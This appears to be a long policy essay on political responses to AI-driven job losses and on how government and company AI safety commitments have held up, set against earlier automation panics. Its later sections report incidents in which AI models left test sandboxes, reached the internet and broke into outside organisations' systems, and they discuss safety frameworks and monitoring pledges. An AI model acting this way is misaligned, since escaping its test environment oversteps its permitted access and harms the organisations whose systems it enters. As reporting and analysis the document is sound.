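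## How are politicians responding to AI's threat to jobs?

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, almost the same as at the end of 1965, when the national commission was finishing its report. Leaders were losing interest in automation then, but politicians are now becoming more interested in it. Members of Congress have introduced bills to measure AI's effect on jobs, pay for training and set up another commission. Two of the best-known politicians on the American left want to stop the construction of data centres, which house the computers AI runs on.

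The job market was weaker in November than the unemployment rate suggests. Employers shed 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. The unemployment rate fell to 4% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year. If all those people had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6%, assuming a labour force of roughly 170 million. That is still far below the 7.1% of May 1961.

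Economists disagreed about what the figures meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because a country near full employment has few people left to hire. Dean Baker of the Center for Economic and Policy Research told Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that employers had added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over the previous three months. He thought that, with net immigration close to zero, this was enough to stop unemployment from rising. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

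### The young people who were not hired

The best evidence of harm is for workers at the start of their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to compare occupations by how much of their work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

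Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people use AI more to help them work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn through practice. Among telephone operators in the 1920s and 1930s, by contrast, older operators lost most and young women found other work.

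The gap remains when the three economists exclude technology firms, and when they account for higher interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used. Their estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method once they accounted for overall changes in each firm's hiring. They see no widespread displacement across the economy and do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. Iscenko and Millet (2026) thought the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study was flawed, but agreed that young workers in these fields were struggling.

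Researchers elsewhere have found less evidence of job losses. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the fall in hiring at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

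The French and American results agree that the change shows up mainly in hiring. Unlike a car worker laid off in 1980, a graduate who sends out 80 applications and gets no interview has no former employer, no union and no date on which a job ended, and cannot know whether a machine, a recession or another applicant was responsible. Such people will be even harder to organise than the displaced workers who failed to save trade assistance.

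### What politicians say in 33 parliaments

The broadest evidence on politicians comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which covers 1,514,950 speeches that members of 33 national parliaments made between January 2023 and April 2026. A search in many languages for terms related to AI and automation found 19,411 relevant speeches. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then picked out the 5,317 that connected the technology with work and recorded whether each speaker described a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The model was not given the speakers' parties.

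A researcher read 538 of the speeches to check the model's labels, which matched the researcher's 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. The labels matched less closely on which policies a speaker favoured, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, large differences between parties are reliable, but small ones are not.

Politicians still rarely talk about AI and work, though they did so about three times as often in early 2026 as in 2023. Multiplying Chueri and Törnberg's shares together gives about one speech in 520 on the subject in 2023, and about one in 175 in early 2026.

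Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI or helping organisations adopt it. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment insurance or a basic income, only 2.3%. These are shares of proposals, and a single speech could contain two.

| Party family | How they describe AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
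| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches in ten | Restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Restriction and investment about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally | Investment |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives, radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches, a threat in about a third | Investment |

In western Europe, workers vulnerable to automation have been more likely to support radical-right parties. Yet those parties talk about AI much as conservatives do, stressing competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. They mostly promise these workers action on immigration and trade, which does not conflict with adopting AI as quickly as possible.

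Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, after accounting for ideology, country and year. Kennedy sounded more alarmed about automation as a candidate than as president, which fits this pattern.

"Restriction" covers much more than saving jobs. The researchers used software to group the restriction proposals by topic, a rougher method than their main one. The largest group, at 36.1%, was about copyright and protection for artists and the media. Safeguards against job loss made up 27.2%, or about 6% of all the responses politicians proposed. Shorter working hours, which the Senate voted for in 1933 and union leaders threatened to fight for in 1962, came up about 45 times in more than three years of speeches.

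The study covers parliamentary speeches, not laws, and it leaves out much of the American debate. It includes only full-chamber debates, and only those in the lower house where a parliament has two, so it excludes the Senate and committee hearings.

### The Sanders report and the data-centre bill

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has gone furthest in forecasting mass unemployment. In October 2025 his minority staff on the Senate committee for health, education, labor and pensions published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, warning that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff also calculated that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week.

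The figure of 100 million is weak evidence because the staff got it by asking ChatGPT to predict the effect on various industries, according to The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation*. Frey and Osborne's 47% was easy to misread, but other researchers could examine the method and produce a rival estimate. A chatbot's answer partly reflects the forecasts in its training data, so it adds little to them. Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that AI could displace 6% to 7% of the American workforce, or about a ninth of the 100 million.

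On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt the building of new AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the halt would end only if Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation that protected Americans' safety and prosperity and expressly ended the moratorium. Because the halt would not expire automatically and Congress has found it so hard to pass any broad AI law, it could last for years.

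Jobs are only one of the reasons for the bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, presents it as a pause to protect humanity. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) mentioned sexual deepfakes and surveillance of Americans.

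This gives the bill a wider base of support than the Triple Revolution memorandum's licensing proposal had, and that base would not disappear if unemployment stayed low. But its supporters may find it harder to agree on which law would be good enough to end the pause, since some worry about electricity bills and others about human extinction. Daly (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to advance.

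### Measuring and training

Most of the other proposals in Congress are more modest. *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, reviews the six bills introduced between mid-March 2025 and mid-March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. Their two main aims were to collect better data and to support training.

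The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require government agencies and companies to report how AI is affecting jobs. The Economy of the Future Commission Act, from Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, would create a commission much like the one in the 1960s. The new commission would have to forecast AI's effects within seven months and recommend laws within thirteen, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. The 1960s commission took about thirteen months from its first meeting to its report. The other four bills are the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act.

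GovAI doubts whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Attributing unfilled vacancies to it would be harder still. Suppose an accounting firm that used to hire ten graduates a year hires six. The partners may have bought AI software, lost a client and raised starting salaries in the same year, and they may not know which of these led them to hire fewer people. Officials had the same trouble with the Trade Adjustment Assistance programme when imports and machines hurt a plant at the same time.

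GovAI also questions whether pilot schemes, grants and tax credits could expand quickly enough if AI affects more people, or affects them sooner, than earlier technologies did. Its analysts think a fuller response would include stronger unemployment insurance, which the 1966 commission also wanted.

In July 2026 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on the PREPARE Act, a bill sponsored by Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, that is meant to improve forecasts of the workers the country will need. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Carol Rogers of the Indiana Business Research Center asked for standard definitions so that statisticians would measure the same thing. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University wanted to link what firms say in surveys about AI to their actual hiring and wages. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce*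 reports that the witnesses largely supported collecting more data. If Congress pays for the data collection, the statistics could be useful long after the alarm about AI is over, as the productivity figures of the 1940s were.

In June 2026 two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, an attempt to deal with AI in a single law. *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, warns employers that the bill would affect how they manage layoffs and treat workers who raise concerns about AI. The bill would also override some state laws, at a time when California, Colorado and Illinois have acted against bias in the AI tools that employers use. Industry, civil society and labour groups all had objections, according to the Washington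 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

The Trump administration has favoured training. Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports that its guidance on AI includes preparing workers for the change. In 2017, by contrast, Trump's first treasury secretary said the loss of jobs to AI was not on his radar. The French government has a view similar to the administration's current one. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the finance ministry's economists, supports both adopting AI and helping workers to change jobs, but notes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment. Simon Nora and Alain Minc gave France much the same advice about computers in 1978.

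A few members of Congress want the government to provide the jobs itself. *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (Main Street Independent, October 2026) reported that Representative Ayanna Pressley of Massachusetts had reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee. Local bodies would run the jobs, which would pay at least $25 an hour, or about $52,000 a year for full-time work. The 1966 commission proposed much the same thing when it asked the government to become employer of last resort. Pressley first introduced her resolution before the recent alarm about AI, just as the retraining bills of the early 1960s had supporters before the alarm about automation. Unlike those bills, the resolution only states a position and would not itself create a programme.

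### Private commissions and company proposals

While Warner and Rounds's commission waits for Congress, private organisations have set up their own. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former Speaker of the House, chair the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce. The conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute, both Washington think tanks, host it. Its members, from business, labour, universities and government, have a year to write policy plans for several possible futures. They hope to influence the platforms of presidential candidates.

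In 1964 Congress required its commission to report to the president and Congress, but nobody in government has to read what the Raimondo–Ryan commission writes. The new commission also depends on donations, which it solicits on its website. However, it avoids the weakness of many earlier bodies, which relied on a single forecast. Some of its plans should still apply if AI destroys few jobs.

The chip maker Nvidia has backed a second private inquiry, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on American competitiveness. Its task force published 19 recommendations in December 2026 for government, employers, unions and others to design or begin within one to two years. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) describes a proposal for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to run a shared database on AI, hiring and wages. For workers, the task force wants paid residencies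 for beginners, training savings accounts that move with people between employers, relocation support and adjustment assistance specifically for AI.

Several of these ideas are old. Kennedy's advisory committee wanted public money to help unemployed people move, and Congress offered adjustment assistance to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The residencies are newer and are a direct response to the decline in hiring of young people. The task force worries that AI may take over the routine tasks that beginners learn from, and that companies will not pay for training if the trainee can leave for a competitor.

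Nvidia would also gain from another recommendation, subsidised AI accounts for students and small businesses, because they would increase demand for the computing that its chips provide. The task force did not give an amount or a definite source of money for its largest idea, an AI Prosperity Fund for training and workers' transitions. The 1966 commission also included a computer maker, Thomas Watson, but it estimated the cost of each version of the minimum income it proposed.

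Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more alarming and more specific warning in May 2025, when he said that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. He suggested that each time someone uses a model, the AI company might pay about 3% of the revenue to the government to redistribute, and admitted that this was against his own interest. He resembles John Snyder, the worried maker of automatic machinery in the 1960s. The proposed tax is evidence against the possible criticism that such warnings are just advertising, since a company trying only to attract customers would be unlikely to propose one.

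### A worried public and hopeful politicians

In February 2026, about 63% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, according to an Economist/YouGov survey reported by PYMNTS. The figure was 62% among Republicans, so the worry hardly depends on party. In France, 62% of people surveyed in 2025 thought AI put jobs at risk.

In Louis Harris's 1965 poll, only 8% of Americans felt threatened by automation at work. Most people now expect job losses, according to YouGov, while most politicians who speak in parliament about AI and work describe an opportunity. Harris asked about people's own jobs and YouGov about jobs in general, which probably explains some of the difference between the polls. But concern has probably grown too, since the average American recently put their own chance of losing their job within five years at 22%.

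Voters are worried about AI's threat to jobs, but parties do not yet feel they must respond. The issue may decide few people's votes, particularly while most people who want work have it. Even so, a politician who campaigned against AI would start with a larger sympathetic audience than Walter Reuther had.

### Alarm without unemployment

American politicians have introduced more bills on AI and jobs while unemployment has stayed near 4%. Alarm about automation followed unemployment in the early 1960s, but three of the five modern episodes have now departed from that pattern: the microchip alarm of 1978, the alarm over the 47% estimate in the 2010s, and the recent alarm about AI.

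Xinhua reports that employers added an average of only 71,000 jobs a month during 2026, which is weak compared with earlier years, and young workers in exposed jobs have suffered losses. These problems are poor support for the prediction, because almost any labour market has some group in trouble, and a prediction that allows this would rarely fail. New technology that people can see for themselves is a better explanation for the recent episodes. British viewers watched a film about the microchip, and hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT.

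The prediction that governments hold inquiries and pay for training before they restrict machines has been more accurate, at least in Washington. Congress has held hearings and considered bills on data, training and a commission, while the bill to halt data centres has little chance. But private groups are doing much of the investigating, and Congress has been slow to act even on measures that both parties like. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Weigh Government’s Role in Lowering AI Risk to Workers* (2026) noted in February that Congress had not passed any wide-reaching AI law. Congress was slow last time too, passing the retraining act more than six years and two recessions after its first hearings on automation.

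Calls to restrict AI are louder than calls to restrict automation were between 1955 and 1966, when hardly anyone with power wanted to slow it. Members of both houses of Congress have proposed a halt to AI's physical infrastructure, and restriction is the radical left's main response in parliaments around the world. But job losses are often not the main reason for these proposals. Some of the most organised supporters of restriction are writers, musicians and publishers defending their copyright, who would want protection whether or not unemployment rose.

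The Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. The CHRO Association, which represents companies' heads of human resources, had already said there was almost no chance of Congress enacting the White House's AI framework if the Democrats won either chamber. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that the Democrats would probably propose incentives for creating jobs and pass laws expanding education and training. If they do, they will have to decide who the training is for. The 1962 retraining law favoured displaced breadwinners and limited people under 22 to 5% of the money for trainees' allowances. This time the people who seem to be losing out are mostly in their early twenties, and many have never had the job that AI may have taken.

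## How well have AI safety commitments lasted so far?

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have also promised to stop people using AI to attack computer systems or make biological weapons, and to keep control of the models themselves. The forecast behind these promises has little to do with jobs, but they are still a useful test of which commitments last after an alarm fades.

Most AI safety commitments have already changed or ended. Politicians and companies weakened nearly all of these before the summer of 2026, when news came out that AI agents had broken into real computer systems. The forecast of harm had hardly had time to fail, so it is hard to argue that leaders lost interest because the harm never came.

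### Biden's executive order

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It used a 1950 defence law to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. The order also dealt with discrimination and disruption to workers, according to its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, titled *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. AGORA now lists the order as defunct.

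In their 2024 platform, the Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which was then less than nine months old. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to end Biden's other measures to regulate advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. His administration saw AI as a race, mainly against China, and thought companies would win it if the government left them alone. The election caused the repeal, though fifteen months without a disaster may have made it easier to defend.

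Some of Biden's policy survived. Trump's July 2025 plan removed regulations but kept money and attention for testing models, biosecurity, and research into how models work internally, according to AGORA's summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*. Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security lasted until 5 June 2026, when Trump replaced it with one directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

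### The two safety institutes

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both still exist, but under new names.

Britain's Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and told it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not bias or freedom of speech. A Conservative government had founded the institute, but Labour had already been in office for seven months by then. A wish to stay close to Trump's new administration probably mattered more than the change of party.

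In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In this case, the change of government is enough to explain what happened.

Neither institute was ever a regulator. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (2026), Zoë Baird, who advised Biden's commerce secretary, notes that the American centre belongs to an agency that builds agreement on technical standards and does not regulate anyone. She wants Congress to set up a commission that would report within six months on what the government should do instead.

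She also gives an example of an institution that changed its purpose and survived. After the Berlin Wall fell, some people in Congress thought the CIA had lost its reason to exist, but a commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards newer threats such as terrorism. The AI institutes have similarly moved towards national security, which politicians of all parties are willing to fund.

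The British institute has benefited from this. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 29 November 2026 the institute's leaders warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods" for making a model reliably act as its developers intend. The latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, building digital defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

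### From safety summits to impact summits

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Kinnard (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Sunak expected the summit's agreements to "tip the balance in favor of humanity". Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in India in February 2026.

France called its summit the AI Action Summit and emphasised investment. Vice-President JD Vance used it to warn against excessive regulation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. India then held an AI Impact Summit. Each host government chooses the agenda, and from Paris onwards the hosts were more interested in economic opportunity than Sunak had been.

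Governments at the Bletchley Park summit asked for a scientific review of AI's capabilities and dangers, and that review has focused more on safety over time, while the summits have focused on it less. The first full edition covered bias, copyright, privacy and the environment as well as catastrophic risks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the first four topics from the second *International AI Safety Report* to concentrate on dangers from the most advanced models, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

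More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can all keep supporting it. The productivity statistics that American unions demanded in the 1940s lasted for a similar reason.

### Laws in Europe and California

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, so Europe already had a bill when the alarm began. Legislators then added rules for general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

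Much of the Act concerns "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who can borrow money. Most of the duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. They were postponed because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late, dozens of large European firms had asked for a pause, and the Commission wanted to make Europe more competitive, reasons that don't depend on whether such software had harmed anyone.

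The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Many more firms had a reason to lobby against the high-risk duties, because those would reach companies in every member state and many industries, while the general-purpose rules affect few developers. American firms organised against the broad regulation of the early 1970s for the same reason.

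In California, industry pressure helped stop a strong bill, SB 1047, from becoming law after legislators passed it in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued those who did not comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected, as did several of the state's Democratic members of Congress.

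Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. He argued that it covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that the state should base its rules on evidence of how AI was developing. Of the weakenings since 2023, this veto comes closest to being justified by the lack of visible harm, though companies had given him other reasons to reject the bill.

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Since January 2026 the largest developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The White House has proposed national legislation that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Congress has not enacted it.

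### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to Biden's White House, and nine more joined over the following year. Their promises included testing models before release, letting outsiders report flaws, and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They intended to keep these promises until regulations covered the same subjects.

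In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies on how well they kept their commitments, using only information the companies had made public. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about how would also have scored zero, so the low average partly reflects secrecy. But the White House had not set up any way to check compliance, so outsiders had no better evidence.

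At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies went further and agreed to publish frameworks that define the threshold at which a model would be too dangerous and say what they would do about it. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not bring its risk below that threshold. These thresholds were close to the measurable triggers that no government had set in the earlier automation panics.

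Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, and several were late. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft, then missed its own deadline for the final version. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing a model before it had published details of its safety tests.

Even so, Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. The frameworks varied in quality. That summer the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, graded seven companies on their safety practices. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company got higher than a D for its plans to keep very advanced AI under control.

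Companies also loosened their own commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its 2023 policy, to train more capable models only once it had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors went ahead. Both companies gave competition as the reason, and neither argued that the danger had turned out to be small.

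California's law does not prevent changes like these. A large developer must follow its framework and publish a justification for any substantial change, but it decides what the framework requires.

### Washington changes course

In May 2026, 15 months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It was reacting to models that could find security flaws extremely quickly. Anthropic had withheld the first of these, Mythos, from the public. Officials therefore changed their minds because of what a model could do, before the summer's reports of break-ins.

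The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to work out how companies should deploy such models. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes the result as a voluntary scheme in which the NSA uses a secret benchmark to decide which models it covers. Developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to be covered, so that they don't break their commitments by accident. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, created to test frontier models, was not one of the three bodies in charge.

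### The break-ins and the pauses

That summer OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

OpenAI's best-known case involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company was about to launch, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported the pause the same day, and Axios put its length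 at two weeks.

OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, required the company to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have finished the safeguards or decided that the model fell short of the threshold. Either way, crossing or nearly crossing the threshold slowed the company by weeks at most.

Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that by then OpenAI employees had resigned, former researchers had issued warnings, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about asking rival labs to join a voluntary pause. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription because it was short of computing power, so slower development might have helped it commercially too. Later that month, the *New York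 Times* reported that executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

On 20 September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October. By November its frontier training ran without a live internet connection, and staff could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

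The company has also asked for rules that would bind its competitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The paper's stated goal is a detailed safety argument like those regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power, though it says nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI.

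Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help build more capable ones.

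Anthropic held back voluntarily nine months after withdrawing its promise to do so. A six-week delay matters in an industry where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public less than two weeks before. But the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei still thinks a general halt is "infeasible and undesirable", and he wants a law that would limit the pace for everyone.

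### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to call AI "Super Intelligence". The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole process.

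The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". Five of the six companies had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden's White House in 2023, and xAI had signed the ones in Seoul. The accord's provisions for outside auditors and oversight by directors go further than the 2023 promises. Yet after the most serious failures so far, the administration asked mostly the same companies for another pledge.

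Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) lists the other members, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

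Trump gave the task force the job of keeping America ahead in AI and protecting Americans' interests, and said it would consult religious organisations, consumers and companies. He set it up without a statute. Agencies created that way were more likely to end in Lewis's data, and a task force that reports to the president will have little protection from his successor.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

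Burnham went further than Trump on 30 November, when he warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles that he wants governments to adopt as a Manchester Compact while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. People should be able to tell when AI goes wrong and intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of criminals' hands.

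Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He asked the AI Security Institute to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

His plan faces American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, though MPs want stronger oversight now.

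Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. Labour is still in office, so a change of government cannot explain why the UK has no such law.

### Which commitments lapsed

| Commitment | What happened to it | Likely main cause |
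|---|---|---|
| White House company pledges, 2023 | Companies kept about half on average | No enforcement |
| Anthropic's promise to hold back training, 2023 | Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 | Competition |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Change of government |
| American safety institute, 2023 | New name and emphasis in 2025 | Change of government |
| British safety institute, 2023 | New name in 2025, more money in 2026 | Foreign policy, focus on security |
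| International summits, 2023 | Wider agenda from 2025 | New hosts, change of American government |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Many frameworks, some late or with ways out | Competition |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | High-risk duties postponed, rules for general-purpose models in force | Industry pressure, late standards |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Newsom vetoed it, then signed a narrower law | Industry pressure, demand for evidence |

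Excluding SB 1047, which never took effect, six of the eight commitments in the table ended or changed form within about three years. At the rate Berry and his colleagues found for American domestic programmes, only about one in eight would have. The comparison is loose, because the table lists the most contested commitments and few of them are programmes with a budget. Still, AI safety commitments seem to have been much less stable than ordinary government programmes.

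The third earlier prediction was that bodies depending on a single forecast lapse when it does not come true. This record cannot test that properly, because the forecast that advanced AI would be dangerous has not failed. Commitments lapsed anyway because a new president, a rival company or a group of lobbying firms opposed them.

The absence of harm probably made it easier to weaken safety commitments. Once it was clear that models could hack, Trump, who had removed Biden's rules, began asking to assess models before release. But he asked for voluntary cooperation, and the EU's postponement took effect in the same summer as the break-ins.

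The fourth prediction, that bodies meeting a lasting need survive with a different purpose, has been more accurate. Both institutes survived by shifting their focus towards national security, and the summits survived by shifting theirs towards investment.

The fifth was that by the time the harm comes, the measures meant to address it are gone or serve someone else. This was largely true in Washington, where Biden's reporting rule was gone and the Treasury and two security agencies had taken the lead from the institute. It was less true elsewhere. California's law was in force during the summer's break-ins, but it defines a serious incident mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a model hacking a company without hurting anyone may not have counted.

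The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect three days after Anthropic's first disclosure. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover the break-ins because they happened while the companies were testing models, and the Act exempts research.

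## How far can automation panics stand in for AI?

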